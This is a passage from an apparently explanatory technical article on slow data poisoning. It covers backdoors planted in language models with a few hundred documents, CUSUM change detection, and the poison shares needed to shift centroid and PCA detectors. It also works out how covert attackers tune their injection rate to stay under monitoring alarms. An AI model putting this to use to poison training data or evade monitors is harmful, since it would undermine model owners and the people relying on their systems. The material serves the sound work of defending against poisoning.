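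The team also varied the spacing. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, adding poison that made it switch from English to German. A model learns from a batch of examples at each step. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth. How often they came made little difference, but denser batches required more poisoned examples in total, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behavior. These runs lasted only a few hundred steps, compared with 143,000 in Pythia's full training, so they don't test much longer gaps.

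Order matters more when a model learns from data as it arrives, because clean data then follows the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's training on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training. Clean data erased more of the backdoor in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero when all the poison came first. Attacks worked best when the poison was spread evenly through fine-tuning, which is roughly what steady injection would produce.

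Filtering may stop more poison than forgetting does. Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments posted on random web pages would reach the training data, using simulated comments and the filters from one public training pipeline. Only 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Of the comments there, 71.9% remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, about 6,500 of them with a comment section, to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. An attack that needs few items in the training data may therefore need many more in the incoming stream.

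Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, made no difference in their test because their filter compared whole documents, and two different pages with the same comment are still different documents. It did help to have a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents is strongest for the gibberish backdoor, which is thus one of the easier kinds of poison to remove by accident.

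Poison also expires if the owner retrains from scratch on only the last *W* days of data. An attacker who needs *N* items in the training data must then add *N*/*W* a day for as long as they want the attack to last. With a 30-day window, an attack that needs 250 items takes more than eight new ones a day.

None of these experiments tested expiry. Nelson and colleagues, for example, didn't measure how the spam filter recovered as old mail dropped out. The arithmetic also holds only if each new model is trained from scratch. If the owner updates the previous model instead, poison that has left the window can still affect the new one, and its influence fades only as the model trains on clean data.

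## What does catching slower injection cost in false alarms?

Lowering a rule's limit catches slow attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. A trade-off curve plots the average detection delay against the average time between false alarms. The detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm it causes.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), gives a small example. They simulated observations with a standard deviation of 1 and raised the average by 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see on a plot. A rule that adds up small excesses raised an alarm 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would have made the rule react sooner, but it would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was partly luck, since the average delay at the higher threshold is well over 200 observations.

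### Adding up small excesses

The rule in that example was CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each day the owner takes *x*ₜ, the amount by which the day's count exceeds the normal average, subtracts an allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

The rule raises an alarm when *S*ₜ passes a threshold *h*. Without an attack, the allowance keeps returning the total to zero. The total can't go below zero. If it could, a quiet month would make it negative, and an attacker could later inject more data before it passed *h*.

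In the mail provider's slice of reports about one bank, honest reports average 25 a day with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the provider sets *k* = 2.5 and *h* = 25, and an attacker starts adding about five fraudulent reports a day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 31 | 27 | 33 | 24 | 34 | 30 | 29 | 36 | 32 |
| *S*ₜ | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |

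No single day passes the three-deviation limit of 40, but CUSUM raises an alarm on day nine.

The total also gives an estimated start date for the attack, the day after the total was last zero. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) applied this method, CUSUM, to a language model's uncertainty about each successive word fragment in a prompt. They were looking for text that an attacker appends to a request to get past the model's refusals, which can read almost like ordinary writing. In one model, 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the appended text, compared with 17% to 46% for rules that scored fixed windows.

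The owner should set *k* to half the daily excess they most want to catch. Among CUSUM charts with the same rate of false alarms, this setting gives the shortest average delay in catching that excess, according to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026). The settings in the example suit an attack of five reports a day.

JMP publishes average delays for a CUSUM chart with these settings and for a chart that checks each day separately against a three-deviation limit. Applied to the bank slice, they give:

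| Fraudulent reports a day | Single-day limit: days to alarm | Fraudulent reports by then | CUSUM: days to alarm | Fraudulent reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 281 | 351 | 139 | 174 |
| 2.5 | 155 | 388 | 38 | 95 |
| 5 | 44 | 220 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 63 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 30 | 2.6 | 39 |

CUSUM does better in every row except the last, and it raises fewer false alarms, one every 465 days on average compared with one every 370 for the other chart. Both charts also flag unusually low counts. A CUSUM that flagged only high counts would raise about half as many false alarms.

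### Why a cleverer rule wouldn't help much

Page arrived at CUSUM by intuition, and the proofs that it was a good rule came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged rules by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the attack starts on the worst possible day after the least helpful run of honest data. CUSUM's worst case is an attack that starts when its total is zero. Let *G* be the average number of days between false alarms. Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible among all rules with the same *G* or a higher one as *G* grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at every *G*.

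These theorems compare rules applied to the same numbers. An owner can do better only by using different numbers, for instance from better slices, or by accepting more false alarms. The theorems also assume that the days are independent, that the owner knows what normal data and attack data look like, and that the attack continues once it has begun. The single-day limit is also optimal, but for a different aim, because it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, as Xie and colleagues explain.

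The theory also gives an estimate of the delay. Suppose an attacker adds *r* items a day to a count with standard deviation *σ*. For each day's count, the owner can calculate how much likelier it would be under attack than on a normal day. If the counts follow a bell curve, the logarithm of that ratio is

(*r*/*σ*²) × (*x*ₜ − *r*/2).

Apart from the constant in front, this is what CUSUM adds up each day when *k* = *r*/2. During an attack the logarithm rises by an average of

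*D* = *r*²/(2*σ*²)

a day, and in normal times it falls by the same amount. Honest data that start from any given day have at most a 1 in *G* chance of ever producing a ratio as high as *G*, so a threshold of ln(*G*) on this scale keeps false alarms at least *G* days apart on average. An attack that gains *D* a day reaches that threshold after about

ln(*G*)/*D* = 2 ln(*G*) *σ*²/*r*² days.

This is the first-order delay, which omits smaller terms. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 2.3/*D* days to it. If an attacker adds five reports a day to the bank slice, *D* is 0.5 and the extra wait is about 4.6 days.

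### How much poison gets in before the alarm?

Multiplying the delay by the daily rate gives the poison that enters before the alarm:

2 ln(*G*) *σ*²/*r*.

Halving the injection rate therefore doubles the amount of poison an attacker can add before an alarm and quadruples the time until the alarm. In the bank slice with *G* = 1,000, or one false alarm in almost three years, an attacker who adds 10 reports a day triggers an alarm after 3.5 days and about 35 reports, while an attacker who adds one a day triggers it after 345 days and 345 reports.

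Suppose the attacker needs 250 items, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. By this formula, they would have to stay below about 1.4 a day, so injecting all 250 would take about 180 days. Accepting ten times as many false alarms (*G* = 100) would raise that only to about 270 days.

These figures are wrong because the formula fails when the attack is slow for the given *G*. It describes what happens when the attack rate stays fixed and *G* becomes very large. At half a report a day, it gives an average wait of 1,382 days, but the rule would raise a false alarm after 1,000 days on average even with no attack.

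Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an attacker who knows *G* and slows down to suit it. They started from exact formulas for an owner who watches a noisy signal continuously. In the notation used here, these are

*G* = (1/*D*)(*e*ᵇ − *b* − 1)

and

delay = (1/*D*)(*e*⁻ᵇ + *b* − 1),

where *b* is the alarm threshold on the logarithmic scale. The owner picks *G*, solves the first equation for *b*, and puts the result into the second. The formulas also work well for daily counts. For five reports a day they give a delay of about 10 days, in line with JMP's figure.

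The next table compares the two calculations for the bank slice at *G* = 1,000, with *k* set to suit each rate.

| Fraudulent reports a day | First-order delay (days) | Reports by then | Exact delay (days) | Reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 5 | 14 | 69 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 86 | 173 | 43 | 86 |
| 1 | 345 | 345 | 111 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 1,382 | 691 | 243 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 34,539 | 3,454 | 683 | 68 |

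Slowing down helps the attacker only up to a point. The average number of poisoned reports added before the first alarm peaks at about 120, when the attacker adds roughly one every two days. At slower rates the number falls, because even a false alarm tends to come before much poison has built up. The average therefore stays below 250 however slowly the attacker goes.

Ramtin and colleagues show that the peak grows with the square root of *G*, so accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts the peak by about two-thirds, from 120 reports to fewer than 40. The first-order formula suggests a much smaller reduction.

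A second paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026), proves matching results for data that arrive one observation at a time. When the attack slows down as *G* grows, but not too quickly, the delay approaches ln(*GD*)/*D* instead of ln(*G*)/*D*. For one report a day, this gives 150 days, which is far closer to the exact figure of 111 than the 345 days given by ln(*G*)/*D*.

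For an attacker who needs 250 items and then stops, the chance of finishing before an alarm is a more useful figure than an average. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) similarly warns that the usual criteria may not suit changes that last a limited time, when an alarm after the change has ended comes too late. In the same continuous model, an attacker who adds one report a day has about a 5% chance of getting all 250 in without an alarm. The chance peaks at about 8% when the attacker adds a little under half a report a day, but the attack then takes well over a year.

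### Choosing *k* without knowing the attack

So far the owner has known the attacker's rate. In practice, the owner sets *k* first and the attacker chooses a rate afterwards.

Suppose the provider tunes its rule to catch ten fraudulent reports a day, so that *k* = 5, and keeps *G* at 1,000. An attacker who adds one report a day raises the average excess to 1, but the total still tends to fall by 4 a day, so only an unusual run of high honest counts can cause an alarm. The average wait rises from 111 days to about 340, long enough for the attacker to add 250 reports. A rule tuned to five a day would shorten the average wait to about 210 days.

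The owner can run several CUSUMs side by side, for example one tuned to ten reports a day, one to three, and one to half a report. If each has *G* = 3,000, the three together raise a false alarm no more than about once in 1,000 days. This adds very little delay against fast attacks, because that delay depends on the logarithm of *G*. It adds more delay against the slowest attacks, and the peak rises from about 120 reports to about 210. Xie and colleagues also describe a version that considers every possible size of attack at once, but it needs more computing because the owner generally can't update it from a single stored number.

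### A thousand slices

A provider doesn't know which bank an attacker will imitate, so it has to watch many slices. If it watches 1,000 slices like this one, each with *G* = 1,000, it gets about one false alarm a day.

Suppose attackers target one of these slices a year. Even if the rule catches every attack, the provider has to look through about 365 false alarms to find one real one. The real alarm may also be hard to tell from the false ones. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to *G*. In the bank slice with *G* = 1,000, an attacker who adds one report every six days triggers an alarm after about 560 days, compared with 1,000 days without an attack. An alarm in that slice is therefore less than twice as likely during an attack as without one, so it gives an investigator almost no evidence of an attack.

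The provider can reduce false alarms by raising *G* in every slice, but this lets the attacker add more reports before the first alarm. The table shows the fastest rate at which an attacker can add 250 reports to one slice before the average time of the first alarm. It again assumes that the rule suits the attacker's rate.

| False alarms from all 1,000 slices | *G* for each slice | Fastest rate that reaches 250 | Time needed |
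|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1,000 | None | – |
| One every ten days | 10,000 | 0.76 a day | 330 days |
| One a month | 30,000 | 1.1 a day | 220 days |
| One a year | 365,000 | 1.8 a day | 140 days |

If the provider accepts one false alarm a day, the average attacker fails to insert 250 reports, but at one a month, an attacker who can spend seven months succeeds. Even the table's strictest limit on false alarms, one a year, forces the attacker to spend more than four months on what a script could otherwise do in minutes. Slowing attackers this much therefore takes few false alarms. Most false alarms come from making the rule sensitive enough to catch the slowest attackers.

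An owner can also reduce the work of checking alarms by using CUSUM to choose which slices get a slower, more demanding examination. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on prompts, sending only those that CUSUM flagged to LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier. On mostly harmless traffic, this reduced the classifier's work by 17% to 22% without making detection worse. The saving is modest, but an owner has more time for a second check when looking for poisoned data than during a live conversation.

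### What real traffic does to these figures

All these calculations assume that daily counts are independent and vary around a constant average. Real traffic violates these assumptions in several ways, most of which increase false alarms.

With *k* = 2.5 and *h* = 25, the bank slice has a false alarm about once every 930 days if the standard deviation is 5. If bursts of honest reports double the variance and the provider doesn't adjust the settings, false alarms come about once every 90 days. They also become more frequent if high counts tend to fall on consecutive days, because the running total then climbs.

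Seasonal changes also cause false alarms. If a tax deadline brings in five extra honest reports a day for a month, the rule will usually raise an alarm after about 10 days, just as it would for an attack. The provider can compare each day with the same season in earlier years, or with a forecast. Xie and colleagues describe a form of CUSUM for data in which each observation depends on earlier ones, and the theory still holds for it. But the owner must know how the data would behave both with and without an attack, and few owners do.

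Lasting growth is harder to deal with. A 4% increase in honest reports about the bank adds one report a day, and no rule that only counts reports can distinguish this from one fraudulent report a day. A more sensitive rule raises false alarms on smaller honest changes, so an owner who wants to catch very slow injection needs to know the normal level precisely. Even after 100 days of clean data, the standard error of the average in this slice is 0.5 reports a day, which is as large as the slowest attacks worth worrying about.

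Some owners deliberately accept many false alarms in exchange for faster detection. *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods* (2012) describes a test on real traffic from an attack that floods a server with connection requests. CUSUM detected the flood after about 0.21 seconds, or 10 samples, and a related rule took 0.14 seconds. The researchers got these short delays by setting the thresholds so low that several false alarms came before the attack. That is reasonable for a flood, because it is obvious once someone looks. Slow poisoning may add only a few extra votes a week, so each alarm takes more work to investigate and is harder to settle.

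### Poison that leaves no excess

CUSUM can add up a small excess, but an attacker who makes each poisoned item look normal may leave almost no excess to add up.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested a CUSUM screen against an attack that alters up to 10% of the records used to fine-tune a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions. The attack is meant to make the robot plan badly, and it can keep each alteration close to the size of the model's ordinary errors.

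The screen compared each trajectory, the record of one attempt at a task, with the predictions of a clean copy of the world model. At each step, it measured the distance between the recorded result and the prediction, subtracted the normal distance and an allowance, and added the remainder to a running total. The trajectory's score was the highest value that total reached. The researchers chose the alarm threshold from clean trajectories, aiming for a 5% false positive rate.

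The tests used two simulated tasks. In MW-Push, a robot arm pushes an object, and in Humanoid-Walk, a human-like figure walks. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Poison | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW-Push | Aggressive | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
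| MW-Push | Stealthy | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-Walk | Aggressive | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-Walk | Stealthy | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The screen caught a fair amount of the aggressive poison on MW-Push and almost none of the stealthy poison on either task. Humanoid-Walk had only 10 clean and 10 poisoned trajectories, so each one counts for 10 percentage points, and in the stealthy test the screen flagged one of each kind. MW-Push had 50 of each, so the difference between 8% and 6% is one trajectory.

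Stealth also limited the damage. On MW-Push, the stealthy attack reduced the robot's average score by about 8%, and Hu, Sun and Zheng found that attacks generally did more harm under looser stealth limits.

The experiment tested small changes to each item, not poison that arrives slowly. All the poison was in a single batch of 5,000 steps, and the screen added up evidence within one trajectory rather than over weeks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well CUSUM detects low-rate injection, where each item may look normal but the extra items still raise the count. The attacker altered existing records and added none, so a rate rule would have had no extra items to count. The researchers note that a stronger detector might succeed. But lowering this screen's threshold would not have helped, because at an AUC of 0.509 it would flag clean trajectories almost as often as poisoned ones.

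## How far can slow injection push a system that keeps retraining?

Each poisoned item that looks normal does little damage, but the damage from many can add up in a system that keeps retraining. The total depends on how much old data the system keeps and how much clean data arrives alongside the poison. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived limits for a simple anomaly rule whose baseline is the average of the data it has accepted.

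### A detector that learns from what it accepts

The detector treats each item's list of features as a point in space. It accepts any new point within a distance *r* of the center, which is the average of its training points. Accepted points enter the average, so each one moves the center a little. The radius *r* stays fixed, and owners usually set it by hand. If the detector learned it from data, the attacker could poison the radius too.

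The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular item, such as a request that breaks into a web server, which lies outside the sphere of accepted points. The attacker can only inject new points, and the detector discards any that fall outside the sphere. The best choice is therefore the point where the line from the center to the target crosses the edge of the sphere. When the detector retrains on this point, the sphere shifts toward the target, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out.

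The displacement *D* is the distance the center has moved toward the target, divided by *r*. If the target starts 1.2*r* from the center, the attacker needs *D* = 0.2 to bring the target just inside the sphere.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the rule and the current center. This assumption is fairly realistic, because anyone who can watch the same traffic can calculate nearly the same average. An attacker who knew less would make slower progress, so the limits would still hold.

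### Unlimited memory and a fixed window

The worst case for the owner is a stream in which every new point is poisoned. If the detector starts with *n* honest points and never forgets any, the average contains *n* + *k* points once the *k*th poisoned one arrives. That point moves the center by *r*/(*n* + *k*). After *i* poisoned points,

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

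Each point moves the center less than the one before. The attacker needs at least *n*(*e*ᴰ − 1) points to reach a displacement of *D*, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the displacement.

Nelson and Joseph published this exponential result in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) explains that the problem came up in the design of virus and intrusion detectors, which are likely targets because other defenses depend on them.

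Unlimited memory makes a detector slow to adapt, though. If a detector has averaged a year of data and honest traffic then shifts permanently, the average needs another nine years at the same volume to cover 90% of the shift. During that time the detector would reject many honest items. To adapt faster, it has to drop or down-weight old data.

Kloft and Laskov's main model keeps the memory at *n* points. Whenever a new point arrives, the detector removes one point's worth of the current average, so the center moves by 1/*n* of the distance to the new point. This is the exponentially weighted moving average described earlier, with *λ* = 1/*n*. A poisoned point on the edge always moves the center by *r*/*n*, which gives

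*D* = *i*/*n*.

The effort now grows only in proportion to the distance. For a detector with *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs:

| Displacement *D* | Poisoned points, unlimited memory | Poisoned points, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data makes a distant target much easier for an attacker to reach, but it hardly helps with a target just outside the sphere. Unlimited memory therefore adds almost no protection against attacks that close.

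Doubling the fixed memory *n* doubles the number of poisoned points the attacker needs, but it also doubles the number of honest points the detector needs to adapt to a real change. The average covers 90% of an honest shift after about 2,300 honest points when *n* = 1,000, and after about 230,000 when *n* = 100,000.

Many systems drop their oldest data instead of a share of the average, which makes the attack faster. The average of a sliding window lags about half a window behind its newest points, and each new poisoned point lies *r* ahead of the average. Once poison fills the window, the center advances by *r* about every *n*/2 points. Reaching *D* = 3 with *n* = 1,000 takes about 1,670 points instead of 3,000. If the detector drops a random point each time, the expected displacement is *i*/*n* again.

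Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule in which each new point replaces the stored point most similar to it. This rule looks safer because a poisoned point should mostly replace earlier poison, which would preserve the variety of the training data. In simulations with 100 starting points and 500 poisoned ones, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, the center still moved at a steady rate. It moved slowly in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions the rule was less secure than removing part of the average. Points in a high-dimensional space are far apart, so replacing even the most similar stored point can move the center a long way.

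These formulas are in terms of points, not days, and assume the detector updates after every point. If it updates once a week, all of that week's poison has to lie within *r* of the same center, so one update can't move the center by more than *r*, however many points the attacker sends. A displacement of 3 would then take at least three weeks and couldn't be achieved in a single burst.

### Honest data pulls the average back

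In most systems, honest data keeps arriving during the attack. Let *v* be the poison share of the incoming data, and assume that honest points are centered on the detector's original center. Once the center has moved by *D*, an honest point lies on average a distance *Dr* behind it and pulls it back by *Dr*/*n*. A poisoned point still pushes it forward by *r*/*n*. The expected change in *D* per incoming point is therefore

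(*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*)/*n*.

The push stays constant, but the pull grows as the center moves away. They balance when

*D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

Starting from zero, the expected displacement approaches this ceiling but never passes it, however long the attack continues. The ceiling is the number of poisoned points per honest point. At a poisoned share of 5% (one poisoned point for every 19 honest ones), it is about 0.053. For *D* = 3, the attacker would have to send three poisoned points for every honest one, a share of 75%.

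Low-rate injection can therefore fail outright. If the mail provider trained a detector of this kind on its 10,000 honest reports a day, an attacker adding 400 fraudulent reports a day could shift the detector's center by an expected 0.04*r* at most. At 100 a day, the limit would fall to 0.01*r*. Slowing down often lets an attacker add more poison before a rule that counts reports raises its first alarm, but it reduces how far the poison can ever shift a moving average.

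Most of the movement comes early. With *n* = 1,000 and a 5% share, the expected displacement reaches 95% of its ceiling after about 3,150 incoming points, only about 160 of them poisoned. After that, the attacker has to keep injecting to hold the center in place. If they stop, honest data halves the displacement within about 700 points.

The ratio of poisoned to honest data sets the ceiling on the eventual damage, and even a detector with unlimited memory has the same ceiling. A longer memory makes the center approach the ceiling more slowly, which gives the owner more time.

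Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a simulation with *v* = 5%, *n* = 100,000 and honest points spread evenly over a disk. They averaged ten runs of 500,000 points each, and the displacement closely followed the predicted curve. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated data satisfied every assumption of the theory.

The ceiling also applies only to the center's average position. Random variation in the data keeps moving the center around that average, and an attacker may need to be lucky only once. Kloft and Laskov's bound on this variation allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 in a long attack with *v* = 5% and *n* = 1,000. That is nearly half the ceiling, so a patient attacker could get a target accepted somewhat beyond 0.053. With *n* = 100,000, the bound shrinks to 0.0024, so a long memory also leaves an attacker little to gain from luck, a benefit that the formula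 for the ceiling doesn't show.

### When the detector starts to reject honest data

The calculation so far includes every honest point in the average, even those outside the sphere, which a real detector would reject. As the center moves toward the target, the detector rejects honest points on the side away from the target, which are the ones that pull the center back most. The center then moves more easily, so the detector rejects more honest points and the attack can speed up.

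Those rejections are false alarms, so the owner can use them as a warning. In Kloft and Laskov's second model, the attack fails if the detector rejects more than a fraction *f* of honest points. The detector then returns to its original center.

The new ceiling follows from the same balance of push and pull. At least a fraction 1 − *f* of the honest points still pull the center back. In the worst case, all the missing ones were at the far edge, and losing them helps the attacker by as much as *f*(1 − *v*) on the scale where the poison's push is *v*. The expected displacement is therefore at most

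(*v* + *f*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)).

This result also requires honest data to be symmetrical along the direction of the attack.

| Poison share | Ceiling if all honest points count | Ceiling with up to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.020 |

Allowing 1% false alarms barely changes the ceiling when the poison share is large, but doubles it when the share is 1%. An owner who relies on the attacker's share being tiny therefore also needs a strict limit on false alarms.

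If the limit on the false-alarm rate were too strict, it would keep switching learning off. To find a workable limit, Kloft and Laskov attacked a web-request detector that normally rejected 0.1% of honest requests, and measured how far this rate rose with different shares of poisoned data. They chose a limit of 0.5%. But they measured the rate on 500 honest requests, so 0.5% is between two and three rejections, too few for a reliable estimate. For real use, they suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, to collect enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it.

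The owner also has to know which rejected items are honest, because a rising rejection rate could also mean that more attacks are arriving and the detector is working well. A set of items known to be honest solves this problem, as long as the set still resembles current traffic.

### Twenty attacks on a web server

The web requests came from ten days of traffic at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. Kloft and Laskov drew 2,950 normal requests at random from about 145,000. For the attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits, which are ways to break into software through a known flaw. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

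In the first experiment, the attacker fully controlled the incoming data. The detector had 250 training points and used the rule that replaces the most similar point. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker overwrote 2% to 35% of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. Progress was only about half as fast as *D* = *i*/*n* predicts, partly because the attacker can't place a real request at exactly the best point in space. The poisoned requests could also become unusually long, so a rule that checks length might catch them.

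So few requests were enough because the exploits already looked fairly normal. They lay between 0.058*r* and 0.179*r* outside the sphere of a detector with 1,000 training points. At such distances, unlimited memory would have given little extra protection.

Kloft and Laskov then calculated the poison share each exploit would need if honest traffic kept arriving. Solving *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*) for the share gives

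*v* = *D*/(1 + *D*).

The results ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and 15 of the 20 exploits needed more than 13%. They tested the nearest and the farthest exploit by simulating attacks at shares just above and below the predicted one:

| Exploit | *D* needed | Predicted share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

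The prediction was accurate in both cases, even though the attacks used real requests and the theory used idealized points. The other 18 shares were calculated from measured distances, without running attacks.

How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5.5% of the traffic depends on the site. On a public site with a million honest requests a day, the attacker would have to send about 58,000 every day, which Kloft and Laskov expect to be very expensive. On an internal server with 200 honest requests a day, 12 would be enough. A detector that learns separately from each small slice of traffic is therefore easier to poison than one that learns from the whole stream, even though poison is easier to spot by counting in small slices.

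### What the ceiling depends on

This ceiling holds only if the honest data stays centered. If honest traffic shifts toward the target by *m* radii, the ceiling rises to *m* + *v*/(1 − *v*). With a 5% share, an honest shift of 0.1 radii raises it from 0.053 to 0.153. Without the shift, the attacker would need a share of about 13% to reach 0.153. An attacker who can predict a change, such as a new version of the website's software, can choose a target in that direction so that honest traffic causes most of the shift. The case study couldn't test this because its honest requests came from one fixed pool.

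The poison share also has to stay low throughout the attack, not just on average over a year, because the center depends on the share over roughly the last *n* points. An attacker who sends 20 requests an hour makes up 2% of the traffic when 1,000 honest requests arrive each hour, but half of it on a quiet night when only 20 do. If the detector's memory covers only a few hours of night traffic, its center can move most of the way toward a ceiling of 1 before morning. A memory of several days would blend the night with the busier hours, and updating after a fixed number of honest items from trusted sources would avoid the problem.

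An attacker who ramps up injection breaks the same condition deliberately. By the time the attacker had gradually raised the mail provider's total to 14,800 reports a day, 4,800 of them were fraudulent and 10,000 were honest. The ceiling for that ratio is 0.48, twelve times the ceiling at 400 fraudulent reports a day. Honest data still exerts a pull, but it limits an attacker only if something else keeps the attacker's share low.

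The last condition is that the model is a simple average. Each accepted point then has the same small influence, and every honest point also pulls on the center that the poison is shifting. Few other models are simple enough for such exact formulas, so Bhargava, in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, looks for ways to estimate the expected minimum number of poisoned samples needed to make a given detector accept an attack.

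### Why a trigger escapes it

A backdoor in a language model breaks this last condition. Souly and colleagues successfully backdoored their largest model with 250 documents, which were such a small share of its training text that, if the model had behaved like the detector's average, the ceiling would have been less than two millionths of a radius.

Every honest web request pulls on the detector's center. But by the rare-word argument, honest documents without the trigger have little effect on a backdoor. Among documents that contain the trigger, the poison share *v* is close to 100%, where *v*/(1 − *v*) has no useful limit. The relevant ratio is therefore the one within the data that teaches the model the behavior in question, and for a rare trigger that data may include no honest documents.

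Souly and colleagues' tests with similar-looking triggers fit this explanation. The model with the English-to-German backdoor generally continued in English when given phrases that resembled the trigger. A model that distinguishes the trigger this well from similar phrases can behave normally on them and still keep the backdoor, so honest text that merely resembles the trigger may do little to remove it.

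This backdoor faded less regularly under clean training than the detector's displacement, which shrinks on average by the same fraction with each honest point. One way of mixing in the poison produced a backdoor that weakened faster at first than the one produced by another method, but was stronger after 3,000 steps of clean training. An owner can't reliably predict from the first few hundred steps how long such a backdoor will last.

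Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to turn this weakening into a defense. They study a model whose owner assigns each training step to one of a group of outside trainers, some of them malicious. A backdoor becomes effective after a certain number of malicious steps, and enough honest steps in a row remove it.

How well this protects the owner depends on how much of a half-finished backdoor an honest step erases. Seddik and colleagues consider two extremes. In the attacker's best case, honest steps erase nothing. In the worst case, a single honest step erases all earlier progress, so the malicious steps must come in a row. If each step has a 5% chance of going to a malicious trainer and the backdoor needs three malicious steps, planting it takes an average of 60 steps in the best case and about 8,400 in the worst.

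Real models presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Seddik and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of success falls to zero over time, but their proof relies on the owner checking some of the steps and penalizing trainers caught cheating, as well as on honest training. In their experiments, checking 10% of steps was enough to suppress the backdoor substantially. The defense also requires that the attacker not know when training will end, because honest training would have no time to remove poison added in the final steps.

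## What happened when slow poisoning was tested?

Researchers have tested slow poisoning mainly on detectors that learn what normal data looks like and keep retraining on recent data. The attacks usually worked, but the attackers often controlled far more of the data than an outsider could supply to a large public system.

### Network traffic

Rubinstein and colleagues from Berkeley and Intel tested their boiling-frog attack on traffic from Abilene, a research network that connected US universities. The attacker controlled one of the network's 12 sites and planned a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. Before the flood, the attacker sent useless traffic, called chaff, along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat heavy, erratic traffic there as normal.

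The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a large set of measurements. Every five minutes it received the traffic volume on each of 54 links, which came to 2,016 sets of measurements a week. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns described normal traffic closely. For each new set, the detector calculated how much of the traffic the four patterns left unexplained, and it raised an alarm if this remainder exceeded a limit. It learned the patterns from the previous week's traffic.

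An example with two links shows how chaff weakens such a detector. Traffic on the links normally rises and falls together, so the measurements lie close to a diagonal line on a graph, with a variance of 100 along the line and 1 across it. A flood on one link moves the measurement off the line by 71% of the flood's size. If the attacker adds chaff with a variance of 99 to that link during the training week, the direction of greatest variation turns 22.5 degrees toward that link's axis, and the same flood moves the measurement off the new line by only 38% of its size. The training data also scatters more widely around the new line, which raises the alarm limit.

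On Abilene, the detector missed more floods as the attacker added more chaff:

| Poisoning before the flood | Added traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% |
| One week | 4% | 8% |
| One week | 10% | 24% |
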